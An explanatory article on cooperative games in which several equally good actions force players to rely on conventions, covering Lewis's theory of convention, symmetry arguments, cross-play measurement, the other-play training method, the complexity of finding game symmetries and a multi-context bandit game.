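# Symmetries among equally good actions in cooperative games, and the conventions they require

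## Cooperative games, ties between good actions, and conventions

A cooperative game is a game in which all players receive the same payoff. Whatever is best for one of them is best for the others, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. Such games also go by the names team games, identical-interest games and common-payoff games, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025). (Economists also use "cooperative game" for games about coalitions and binding agreements, which are a separate subject.)

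Players who share a goal can each choose sensibly and still fail if two actions are equally good and they cannot confer, because they may choose different ones. For example, two friends who want to dine together may go to different restaurants if they like both equally and cannot reach each other. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. A common way to solve it is a convention, an arbitrary choice that everyone involved happens to follow. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in 1969, and researchers who train artificial agents to play together now use it to describe what those agents learn.

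### Policies and best responses

A very small cooperative game has two players and two buttons, A and B. Each player presses one button without seeing or hearing the other. If both press A, each receives 1 point. Otherwise, they receive 0. The payoff is the same for both players, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

| | Partner presses A | Partner presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player presses A** | 1 | 0 |
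| **Player presses B** | 0 | 0 |

A context is a situation in which the players must choose an action; many papers call it a state. The button game has one context, while a longer game has many, each with its own payoffs. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, given what that player has seen. It can involve chance, as in "press A with probability 3/4". A best response to a partner's policy is a policy that earns the highest possible average payoff when played with it.

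Suppose the partner presses A with probability q. Pressing A then earns q on average, and pressing B earns 0. So A is a best response to every partner, including one who never presses A, since both buttons then earn 0. A player can work this out from the table without knowing anything about the partner.

### When a tie matters

Now give the game more than one good cell. In the mildest version every combination pays.

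| All combinations pay | Partner presses A | Partner presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player presses A** | 1 | 1 |
| **Player presses B** | 1 | 1 |

The two buttons are equally good, and it does not matter which one each player presses. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) call a choice surely winning if it wins whatever the other players do, and both buttons meet that definition. Two players who each choose by tossing a coin therefore score 1 every time.

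The trouble starts when only matching choices pay.

| Only matching choices pay | Partner presses A | Partner presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player presses A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player presses B** | 0 | 1 |

If a partner presses A with probability q, pressing A earns q on average and pressing B earns 1 − q. The best response is A if q is above one half, B if it is below, and either button if it is exactly one half. So the player needs to know q, which the table doesn't give. Two players who each toss a coin score one half on average, although they would score 1 if both pressed A or both pressed B.

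There is also a game in which the partners must split up.

| Only different choices pay | Partner presses A | Partner presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player presses A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Player presses B** | 1 | 0 |

*Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on Lewis's theory, gives the example of social dancing, where the couple succeeds when one partner steps forward and the other steps back. Division of labour has the same structure. In such games, button A earns 1 − q and button B earns q, so the best response again depends on the partner, and players who toss a coin again score one half.

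A context is tied if it has two or more equally good joint choices and the partners must make compatible picks. The matching game and the splitting game each consist of one tied context. The game in which every combination of actions is rewarded has no tied contexts, however many equally good actions it offers.

Whether players must choose the same action or different ones can depend on how their actions are named. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) takes a game that rewards only matching choices and renames one player's two actions but not the other's. The resulting game rewards only different choices. Two cars that meet head-on in a narrow street are another example. To pass each other, the drivers must choose the same word if each thinks in terms of "my left" and "my right", but different words if they think in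 terms of the east and west sides of the street. "Choose the same action" is therefore a definite instruction only for players who already share names for their actions.

### Symmetry, equal payoffs and labels

Swapping the names A and B for both players in the matching game leaves the payoff table unchanged. The cell in which both press A becomes the cell in which both press B, and each mismatch becomes the other. Such a relabelling is a symmetry of the game. The formal definition goes back to John Nash in 1951. In Tewolde and colleagues' formulation, a symmetry is a one-to-one map φ on the players' actions that sends all of one player's actions to the actions of a single player and preserves every payoff. When φ sends each player's actions to that same player's actions and the players share a payoff u, preserving payoffs means that u(φ(a)) = u(a) for every combination of actions a.

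For games that unfold over time, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, require the relabelling to preserve how the game moves from one state to the next and what each player observes, as well as payoffs. In their example, a robot is in a square room with a goal at the centre. Turning the map of the room upside down is a symmetry if the commands "up" and "down" are also swapped.

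Two actions are interchangeable if some symmetry turns one into the other, which is a stronger condition than having equal payoffs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round game in which two actions have equal payoffs but are not interchangeable. If both players open with action 0, they receive a point immediately. If both open with action 1, they receive the point a round later. The totals are equal, but swapping the actions is not a symmetry because it changes when the point arrives. Two careful players could in principle use this difference to coordinate, for instance by both reasoning that they should take the earlier point. But Muglich and colleagues show that for a learner that considers only total returns, the opening choice has the same values as in the plain matching game, and the learner may settle on either action. Ties can therefore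 cause trouble for learners even without a symmetry. When there is a symmetry, the rules of the game give even clever players no basis for choosing between the actions.

People often choose between equally good actions by using labels from outside the rules. A label is a name, position or colour that lets both partners tell interchangeable actions apart. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, choosing at random succeeds one time in a hundred on average. But Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues recount in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that people tend to converge on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

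A label helps partners coordinate only if both of them have it. Aharon and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice coordination questions and shuffled the order of the options. More reasoning did not improve coordination. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on its list, which doesn't help when the partner sees the options in a different order.

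### Lewis on convention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's view of a convention as "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". Driving is the usual example. Everyone keeps to the right in the United States and to the left in the United Kingdom, and both practices work equally well.

His full definition has five clauses. Applied to American drivers, it requires that everyone keeps right; that everyone expects everyone else to keep right; that everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; that everyone prefers that the last driver keep right if all the others do; and that everyone would prefer that the last driver keep left if all the others did. These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so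 on.

The fifth clause makes the convention arbitrary, because it requires that a different practice would also have worked. Eating and sleeping are regularities but not conventions, because they have no such alternative. The second and fourth clauses make the convention self-sustaining. A driver who expects others to keep right has a strong reason to keep right, and without that expectation, the reason disappears. A convention doesn't need an explicit agreement. David Hume, whose eighteenth-century account Lewis developed, gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without discussing it.

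Critics have challenged almost every part of this definition. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. Members of an isolated society, for example, might believe that theirs is the only possible language. Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, among others, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending for example on how likely a solution was to emerge. *Convention for One* drops the requirement of a group. On this view, a woman has a convention with her later self if she tips over her medicine bottle at night to tell herself in the morning that she has taken her pill.

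Lewis's clauses about knowledge and preference are hard to apply to trained agents, because it is unclear what a neural network expects of its partner, or whether it expects anything. Work on such agents therefore mostly uses a less demanding definition. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), by Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, for example, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one of several that a group of partners might have converged on. This definition keeps the parts of Lewis's theory that bear on ties: a recurring problem, more than one solution, and success that depends on the others following the same solution.

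Shih and colleagues use this notion to divide what a player learns into two kinds. One is rule-dependent behaviour, which the game's payoffs determine regardless of the partner. Examples are pressing A in the first button game and dribbling in basketball, which a player need not relearn for a new team.

Behaviour is convention-dependent if its success depends on which convention the partner follows. Pressing A in the matching game is convention-dependent, and so is using a hand signal to request a particular pass.

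The border between pure reasoning and convention is not always sharp. Goranko and colleagues tried to determine which win-or-lose games perfectly rational players could solve with no communication and no conventions, even if they came "from different galaxies". Such players can pick a choice that is sure to win, but they cannot solve the problem of the two cars in the narrow street. Other cases depend on principles of reasoning that some would call purely rational and others would call a shared habit, and Goranko and colleagues found it "highly nontrivial" to draw the line.

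### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Ties show up in measurements when partners change. In self-play, a training program controls all the players and adjusts their policies together until the team scores well. Write π for a team's joint policy, with π₁ in the first seat and π₂ in the second, and J for the average payoff. The self-play score is J(π₁, π₂), the score of agents playing with the partners they trained with. For a second team ρ from a separate training run, the cross-play score exchanges partners and averages over the two ways of doing it:

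XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

Researchers usually train several teams with the same method and change only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. They then pair the first player from each team with the second player from every team. Suppose three runs on the matching game produce two teams that press A and one that presses B.

| | Second player from run 1 (A) | Second player from run 2 (A) | Second player from run 3 (B) |
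|---|---|---|---|
| **First player from run 1 (A)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **First player from run 2 (A)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **First player from run 3 (B)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The other six cells hold the scores of mixed pairs, which average one third. If each run is equally likely to end at A or at B, the expected cross-play score is one half, but three runs always average either 1, when all three teams agree (a quarter of the time), or one third. A few seeds can therefore give a misleading estimate. Cross-play scores also depend on the penalty for a mismatch. In an example from Muglich and colleagues, two people greet each other with a handshake or a fist bump, gaining 1 if they match and losing 1 if they do not. Each convention scores 1 in self-play, but pairing the two scores −1.

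*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) treats a large gap between average performance in self-play and in cross-play as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training. In the first button game, competent teams show no gap. In the matching game, the expected gap is one half.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses the pattern of high and low cells to sort policies into conventions. A policy that adapts to its partner may belong to several conventions, and some may yield higher rewards than others.

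The gap is still a crude measure. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game it operated. Weak players also score badly with strangers, for reasons unrelated to convention, so Wolski and colleagues discarded training set-ups with poor self-play scores before comparing the rest.

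These measurements concern zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a new partner without any shared training or history. Hu and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of several firms whose self-driving cars must deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic. The firms can agree beforehand on a training method, but not on the policies it produces. A policy can still react to what the partner does during the game, but it cannot draw on earlier games together.

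Cross-play between seeds is an easier substitute for the real test, in which separate teams of engineers would each write their own program. To check the substitute, Wolski and colleagues varied the details of the training code for agents that play a cooperative game called Yokai. They trained the agents with other-play, a method that scores a policy against randomly relabelled versions of itself. Agents from the same version of the code averaged 4.89 points with one another, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one method in one game. Some researchers also pair agents from entirely different training methods, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play.

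## The lever game: one choice among several equal options

Hu and colleagues enlarged the matching game from two buttons to ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without conferring, and they receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. They play only one round, so neither can learn from a mismatch. The game consists of a single tied context with ten equally good joint choices, which makes the effect of the tie easy to calculate.

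### The chance of a match

If a player pulls each of k levers with probability 1/k, they match their partner with probability 1/k, whichever lever the partner pulls. With ten levers, the probability is one tenth.

If N players must all pick the same lever, each player other than the first matches the first player's choice with probability 1/k, so all N players match with probability 1/k^(N−1).

| | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
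|---|---|---|---|
| **2 levers** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **5 levers** | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/125 |
| **10 levers** | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

When players choose at random, adding players lowers the chance that they all pick the same lever more than adding levers does. Doubling the levers from ten to twenty halves the chance for two players, while adding a third player to the ten-lever game divides it by ten.

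Players could do better by favouring the same lever. If both pull lever 1 half the time and spread the other half evenly over the remaining nine, they match 28% of the time. But if one player favours lever 1 and the other favours lever 2, they match only 8% of the time, which is worse than the 10% a player gets with any partner by choosing evenly.

### Why the payoffs cannot single out a lever

It may seem that a clever enough player could find some reason to prefer one of the ten levers. The argument from symmetry rules this out for any method that uses only the payoffs:

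1. The method takes the payoff table as its input and returns a probability for each lever.
2. Swapping the names of two levers, say 3 and 7, for both players leaves the table unchanged.
3. The method therefore has the same input before and after the swap, so it returns the same probabilities.
4. But the swap also exchanges the probabilities of levers 3 and 7. They can stay the same only if they were equal.
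5. The same holds for every pair of levers, so each lever gets probability 1/10.

A policy is symmetry-respecting if no symmetry of the game changes it. It then treats interchangeable actions alike, and the ten-lever game has only one such policy.

An agent trained by self-play ends up pulling the same lever every time, but chance events in the training run determine which lever. As Hu and colleagues point out, a training method without access to labels must produce every relabelled version of a policy equally often. Across many runs, a tenth of the agents therefore pull each lever. Partners from the same run match because the same chance events shaped both of them. Similarly, two people can match every time by using the same roll of a ten-sided die to choose a lever, even though each lever comes up a tenth of the time.

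The argument also applies to a rule such as "if there is a tie, take the first lever on the list", because the order of the list is a label. Alphabetical order has the same weakness. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which translation reverses the order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Hu and colleagues leave labels out of their game to find out what players can still achieve when they share only the rules.

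In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested the argument with a game in which two agents had to pick the same card from five equally good ones. They ran each training method with 48 random seeds. Ordinary self-play agents always matched their training partners, but matched agents they had not trained with only at the chance rate of one in five. Agents trained with other-play, which removes arbitrary preferences for a colour or position, matched both kinds of partner only at the chance rate.

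The remaining option is to give the agents a history during the game itself. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's neural network weighted over seven steps before the final choice. They also trained the agents to direct their attention to the cards and to follow each other's attention. These agents matched their training partners 87% of the time and strangers 82% of the time. The signal helped only when combined with other-play. Without other-play, the agents fell back on private conventions and again matched strangers only by chance.

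### A lever that pays less

Hu and colleagues then lower the payoff of one lever to 0.9 and leave the other nine at 1. Two players who choose at random among the nine better levers match with probability 1/9, so they earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9. This change raises the score that strangers can reach from 0.1 to 0.9, because the lower payoff distinguishes that lever from the rest.

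The same comparison works for any number of levers. Let k tied levers pay 1 and one other lever pay u. A symmetry-respecting policy pulls the odd lever with some probability r and each tied lever with probability (1 − r)/k. Two players with this policy earn on average

u r² + (1 − r)²/k

The first term comes from matches on the odd lever and the second from matches on the tied ones. The curve opens upwards in r, so its highest point is at r = 0 or r = 1. The players earn 1/k at r = 0 and u at r = 1, so the odd lever is the better choice when u is greater than 1/k.

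With two tied levers, the odd one must be worth more than 0.5 to be the better choice. The threshold is 0.11 with nine tied levers and 0.01 with a hundred. For N players and k tied levers it falls to 1/k^(N−1), so three players should prefer the odd lever to nine tied ones even if it is worth only 0.02. Two players who mix the two approaches by choosing evenly among all ten levers earn 0.099 on average, slightly less than the 0.11 they would earn by ignoring the 0.9 lever.

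In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players earn 12 points if they both choose yellow, both choose blue or both choose green, and 10 if they both choose red. Players who choose at random among the three colours worth 12 match a third of the time and earn 4 on average, so red is better. If the three payoffs were instead 11.9, 12 and 12.1, perfect reasoners with perfect information could both choose the colour worth 12.1. However, Tewolde and colleagues cite the economist Eric van Damme's argument that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to choose red.

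Labels can also compete with payoffs. Hayler and colleagues asked language models to write programs for a lever game in which one lever paid 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. Players could coordinate using either feature, provided both used the same one, but the models did not agree on which to use. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the best-paying option across the games of this kind. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difficulty is not specific to them, because a second distinguishing feature gives players another choice to agree on.

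The 0.9 lever stands out because its payoff is unique, but choosing it works only if the partner has followed the same reasoning. Self-play never settles on that lever, because a team that trains together can earn 1. An agent that pulls it with a self-play partner will therefore score exactly 0, which is worse than the 0.11 that two self-play agents from different runs can expect.

Suppose the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability r and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9r on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − r)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice when r is above about 11%, so a player should pull it if they think there is even a one-in-eight chance that the partner has followed the argument for it.

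### Other-play

Hu and colleagues built this reasoning into other-play. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), whereas other-play relabels the second player's policy at random before scoring the pair:

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, E_φ is the equally weighted average over all its symmetries, and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy relabelled by φ. If π₂ always pulls lever 3 and φ relabels lever 3 as lever 7, then φ(π₂) always pulls lever 7.

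The training program draws a separate relabelling for each player in every episode. Two agents that have both learned to pull "lever 3" then pull different levers most of the time. The 0.9 lever keeps its label under every relabelling, so agents that pull it always match.

The main result about other-play is that this score equals the average score of two strangers who each pick a relabelled version of the policy at random. The proof uses two facts. First, applying the same symmetry to both players does not change their score. For example, if both switch from lever 3 to lever 7, they still match. Second, a fixed symmetry followed by a random one is again a random symmetry, just as shuffling a deck gives a random order whatever order it started in.

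Let ψ be a second symmetry, drawn independently of φ. By the first fact, applying ψ to both players changes nothing:

J_OP(π) = E_φ,ψ [ J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))) ]

By the second fact, ψ following φ is a random symmetry that is independent of ψ alone, so a single independent φ can take its place:

J_OP(π) = E_φ,ψ [ J(ψ(π₁), φ(π₂)) ]

Each player now has an independent random relabelling of the levers. For the policy "always pull lever 3", the relabellings spread each player's choice evenly over the nine tied levers, so the score is 1/9. They don't affect the policy "always pull the 0.9 lever", which scores 0.9.

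Hu and colleagues conclude that designers who cannot share labels should agree on other-play. A method without labels can only produce mixtures of relabelled policies, and other-play looks for the mixture with the highest score. If one designer uses it, the other cannot do better than to use it too. They call this a meta-equilibrium because the designers are choosing training methods rather than actions. The conclusion needs to be qualified for games where other-play leaves several equally good but incompatible answers, such as a two-round version of the lever game.

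They tested both methods on the game with the 0.9 lever, using 30 random seeds. Self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner. Since the calculation already gives the best policy for each method, the experiment mainly confirms that training finds it.

### When a mismatch costs points

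Players who fail to match in the lever game miss only the point they could have earned. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which players lose points if they choose different tied actions, and a third action is safe.

| | Partner takes action 1 | Partner takes action 2 | Partner takes action 3 |
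|---|---|---|---|
| **Player takes action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player takes action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player takes action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads a team to choose either action 1 or action 2, for a score of 2. When agents from different runs are paired, half the pairs score 2 and half score −2, so the average is 0. Swapping actions 1 and 2 is the only change of labels that preserves the payoffs. Other-play therefore gives "always take action 1" a score of 0 and "always take action 3" a score of 1, so it chooses action 3.

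Unlike the 0.9 lever, action 3 needs no cooperation. It earns 1 even if the partner was trained through self-play. Compared with action 3, action 1 earns one point more if the partner takes action 1 and three points less if the partner takes action 2. Action 1 is therefore better only if the partner is more than three times as likely to take action 1 as action 2.

Penalties also change the effect of adding tied options. Suppose k tied actions pay 2 for a match and −2 for a mismatch. Two players who choose among them at random average 0 when k is 2, −0.67 when k is 3 and −1.6 when k is 10. As k grows, the average falls towards −2, whereas without the penalty it would fall towards 0.

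A designer must know the game's symmetries in advance to use other-play. Forkel and colleagues studied a method that doesn't require this knowledge. During training, it rewards a policy for high entropy, which means spreading its choices more evenly over the available actions. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough entropy bonus leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the symmetries.

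They tried six sizes of bonus on the game above, with five runs each. With a bonus of 1.0 or less, the runs still broke the tie between actions 1 and 2. With a bonus of 1.2 or more, the runs did not break the tie, and the agents became fully compatible. This happens because a partner who takes actions 1 and 2 equally often makes both worth less than action 3, so action 3 becomes the most probable choice.

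In some games, a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary choices also prevents the agents from learning to play well. The bonus doesn't help if every option is tied. When Benintendi and colleagues tried it on their five cards, which offered no equivalent of action 3, no size of bonus raised the score with strangers above chance.

### Why the number of symmetries misleads

Counting a game's symmetries can greatly overstate its difficulty. Nine tied levers can be rearranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, but two players who choose among them at random match one time in nine.

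There are 362,880 ways to relabel all nine levers, but a match depends only on where one of them goes. Of these relabellings, 40,320 turn lever 3 into lever 7, and the same number turn it into any other given lever. Each destination therefore has a probability of 40,320/362,880, or 1/9.

The number of levers reveals little about a game, as these four games with ten levers each show. The last column gives the best average score two players can get when both use the same symmetry-respecting policy.

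| Payoffs for a match | Relabellings of the levers | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten levers pay 1 | 3,628,800 | 0.1 |
| Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0 | 362,880 | 0.11 |
| Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9 | 362,880 | 0.9 |
| One lever pays 1 and nine pay 0.5 | 362,880 | 1 |

The last three games have the same number of symmetries but very different scores. In the last game, the tie does no harm because the players don't want any of the tied levers.

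A game can also have few symmetries and still be hard. Suppose nine levers are arranged in a ring, and players receive 1 for choosing the same lever and 0.1 for choosing neighbouring levers. The only relabellings that preserve these payoffs are the ring's 18 rotations and reflections. These can map any lever to any other, so the chance of a match remains 1/9.

An orbit is a full set of actions that the symmetries can turn into one another. The colour game has two orbits, one containing red and the other containing yellow, blue and green. Tewolde and colleagues show that a policy respects the symmetries exactly when it gives equal probability to all actions in the same orbit. A player who knows the orbits and their payoffs can therefore ignore the full list of relabellings.

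### How hard symmetries are to compute

The symmetries of the lever game are obvious from its description, but those of a large payoff table with no description have to be found. Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has any symmetry, other than the one that leaves every label in place, is as hard as deciding the same for a graph, which is a network of points joined by lines.

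One direction of the proof turns a graph into a cooperative game. Each player has one action for every point in the graph. The payoff depends on whether the two players choose the same point, two points joined by a line, or two points with no line between them. A relabelling of the actions preserves the payoffs exactly when it preserves the lines, so a fast method for finding the symmetries of games would also give a fast method for graphs. Two players are enough for this result.

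Describing all the symmetries of a game is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. When Tewolde and colleagues wrote in 2025, no known algorithm solved either problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. László Babai's 2016 algorithm for graph isomorphism comes close.

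An algorithm can find all the symmetries in polynomial time, however many players there are, if the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit. It can also quickly find the symmetries that exchange players but keep the names of the actions. Finding symmetries becomes difficult when several players have many actions each.

Players who know the symmetries still need a good policy that respects them. Tewolde and colleagues studied the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a cooperative game, players who may ignore the symmetries can easily find one by taking the cell with the highest payoff in the table. But in the colour game, that cell might be "both choose blue", which treats blue differently from yellow and green.

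If each player chooses red with probability r and divides the rest evenly among the other colours, the average score is 10r² + 4(1 − r)². Three values of r give an equilibrium: 1, which scores 10; 0, which scores 4; and 2/7, which scores about 2.9. Finding an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee finding the best one. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for all four colours (r = 1/4) and improves its score by small steps in r will move away from red and end at a score of 4, because red scores less on average than the other colours when the partner chooses it only a quarter of the time.

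Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is CLS-complete in cooperative games. CLS ("continuous local search") is a class of problems that includes finding a point where gradient descent, the method of repeated small improvements, can stop. The result implies that no general method is likely to be much faster than gradient descent in the worst case. Their proof used five-player games, but Ghosh and Hollender had already shown in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) that two players are enough. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that finding a symmetric solution when two sides have opposed interests is complete for PPAD, a class that contains CLS and may be harder.

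The lever games are much easier than these worst cases. Tewolde and colleagues showed that the search takes polynomial time if the number of orbits stays below a fixed limit. Nine tied levers and one odd one make two orbits, so the only unknown is the probability of pulling the odd lever. Ten equal levers make a single orbit, so there is nothing to compute.

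## A bandit game with one to four tied contexts

The lever game has one context, so partners have only one tie to settle. Shih and colleagues studied a bandit game, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, with four contexts, of which one to four are tied. Every context offers the same eight arms. Both players see the current context, and each pulls one arm without conferring. They receive 1 point if they pull the same arm and it is good in that context, and nothing otherwise.

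The contexts have the numbers 1 to 4, the arms have the numbers 1 to 8, and m stands for the number of tied contexts. In each of the contexts from 1 to m, two arms are good: the arm with the context's own number i, and arm i + 4. In every other context, only arm i is good. With m = 2, the game looks like this:

| Context | Good arms | Tied? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 and 6 | Yes |
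| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | No |

In contexts 3 and 4, the payoffs identify a single arm, so good play depends on the rules. In contexts 1 and 2, the payoffs rule out six of the eight arms, and the choice between the remaining two depends on a convention.

### How difficulty grows with the number of ties

Suppose two strangers know which arms are good in each context and choose among the good arms at random. They always match in an untied context and match half the time in a tied one. If they play each of the four contexts once and m of them are tied, they score 4 − m/2 points on average, or 1 − m/8 per context. The probability that they match in all four contexts is 2^−m. A convention for the whole game specifies one of two arms in each tied context, so there are 2^m conventions.

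| Tied contexts (m) | Average score per context | Chance of matching in all four | Number of conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1/16 | 16 |

Each added tie lowers the average score by half a point and halves the chance of a perfect result. The average matters when points add up across contexts, as they do here. If a single mismatch made the whole attempt fail, the chance of a perfect result would matter instead, and the players would in effect face a lever game with 2^m levers, each a complete convention.

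Strangers without labels cannot do better than these figures. No other context rewards either of the two good arms in a tied context, so those arms are interchangeable, and the game has no counterpart to the 0.9 lever.

Knowing the rules still helps a lot. Against a partner who always pulls a good arm, a player who picks among the eight arms at random matches one time in eight. Choosing only among the good arms raises the match rate to one half, even when all four contexts are tied. If each self-play run breaks each tie at random, the expected gap between self-play and cross-play is m/8 per context.

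The calculation extends to contexts with any number of good arms. If context i has k_i of them and there are n contexts, then strangers who choose at random among the good arms have

- an average score per context of (1/k_1 + … + 1/k_n)/n,
- a chance of matching everywhere of 1/(k_1 × … × k_n), and
- k_1 × … × k_n possible conventions.

Games with the same number of conventions can therefore differ in difficulty. One context with eight good arms allows eight conventions, and so do three contexts with two good arms each. In a game of four contexts, where the others are untied, strangers average 0.78 per context in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The first average is higher because strangers can fail to coordinate in only one context instead of three.

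With N players, each 1/k_i becomes 1/k_i^(N−1), as in the lever game. Three players with four two-way ties average 0.25 per context and get every context right one time in 256.

### What it costs to learn a partner's convention

A player doesn't need to try the sixteen conventions one by one if the partner is consistent and visible. A consistent partner pulls the same arm whenever a context returns, and a visible partner lets the player see which arm they pulled. The player can then copy that arm the next time the context comes up. One observation settles each tied context, so m observations settle a convention with m tied contexts. The player misses m/2 times on average, and at most m times.

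Identifying one of the 2^m equally likely conventions takes m yes-or-no answers, one from each tied context. The number of answers needed therefore grows linearly with m, even though the number of conventions grows exponentially.

With two good arms, the player doesn't need to see which arm the partner pulled. If the partner pulls only good arms, a score of 0 means that the partner pulled the other one. Seeing the partner's choice matters more when there are more good arms. With eight, a player who sees the choice misses at most once, while a player who sees only the score has to try the arms in turn and misses 3.5 times on average.

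Learning time grows linearly with the number of ties because the players get separate feedback for each context. If they found out only whether they had matched in all contexts at once, it would grow exponentially, because each miss would rule out just one convention. With four ties, a player might fail 15 times before finding the right one, and with ten ties, 1,023 times.

The order in which contexts appear affects how many rounds the players need to meet every tied context, but not the number of misses. If each round draws one of the four contexts at random, they need 4 rounds on average when m = 1 and about 8.3 when m = 4.

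The argument also assumes that only one player adjusts. If both players copy each other's last choice, they can swap arms and fail to match again.

### A partner's convention as a function

Shih and colleagues describe a partner mathematically by separating what the task determines from what the partner brings. They consider a family of tasks with the same contexts and actions but different payoffs. For a context s and a partner action a_p, they define

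Q_s(a_p) = max over a_e of Q(s, a_e, a_p)

Here a_e is the action of the agent being trained, a_p is its partner's action, and Q(s, a_e, a_p) is the total payoff the pair can reach after taking these two actions. Q_s(a_p) is therefore the value of the partner's action if the agent responds as well as possible. The values of the eight arms are (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) in context 1 when it is tied, and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in context 3 when it is untied.

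A partner's convention is a function, ρ, that takes the context and this list of values and returns an action. When several actions are equally good, ρ determines which one the partner takes. In context 1, for example, one partner's ρ returns arm 1 and another's returns arm 5. Context 3 has only one good action, arm 3, so every rational partner's ρ returns it.

This model lets us predict a partner's choice in two ways. If many partners pull arm 3 in context 3, that arm is probably worth much more than the others, so a new partner will probably pull it too. And if a context has the same list of values in two tasks, the same partner will make the same choice in both. Although a task can determine what every partner does in a given context, no sensible partner pulls the same arm in every task, because in some tasks that arm gives no reward.

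Whether a single good action fixes every partner's choice depends on how rational the partners are. Shih and colleagues suggest Boltzmann rationality as an example of how choices might vary across partners. In this model, the share of partners who choose an action is proportional to e raised to its value. If the one good arm pays 1 and the other seven pay 0, only 28% of partners would pull the good arm, because e/(e + 7) ≈ 0.28. If it paid 10, more than 99.9% would pull it. How sharply rules and conventions separate therefore depends on how much the payoffs differ relative to how often partners make mistakes.

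The model also assumes that a partner's choices in different contexts are uncorrelated, so learning what the partner does in context 1 gives no information about context 2. This assumption fits the calculation above, in which each tie requires one observation.

### Separate modules for the task and the partner

The aim of the method is to keep knowledge of the rules when the partner changes and knowledge of the partner when the rules change. To do this, Shih and colleagues divide the agent's neural network into two kinds of module. A task module, shared by all partners, takes the context s and produces two outputs: a probability for each arm, written g^t(a|s), and a list of numbers, z, that describes the context. Each partner i also has a partner module, which takes z and produces its own probability for each arm, written g_i(a|z). The agent's policy with partner i is proportional to the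 product of the two:

π_i(a|s) ∝ g^t(a|s) × g_i(a|z)

The partner module doesn't predict the partner's action. It adjusts the agent's own action to suit that partner.

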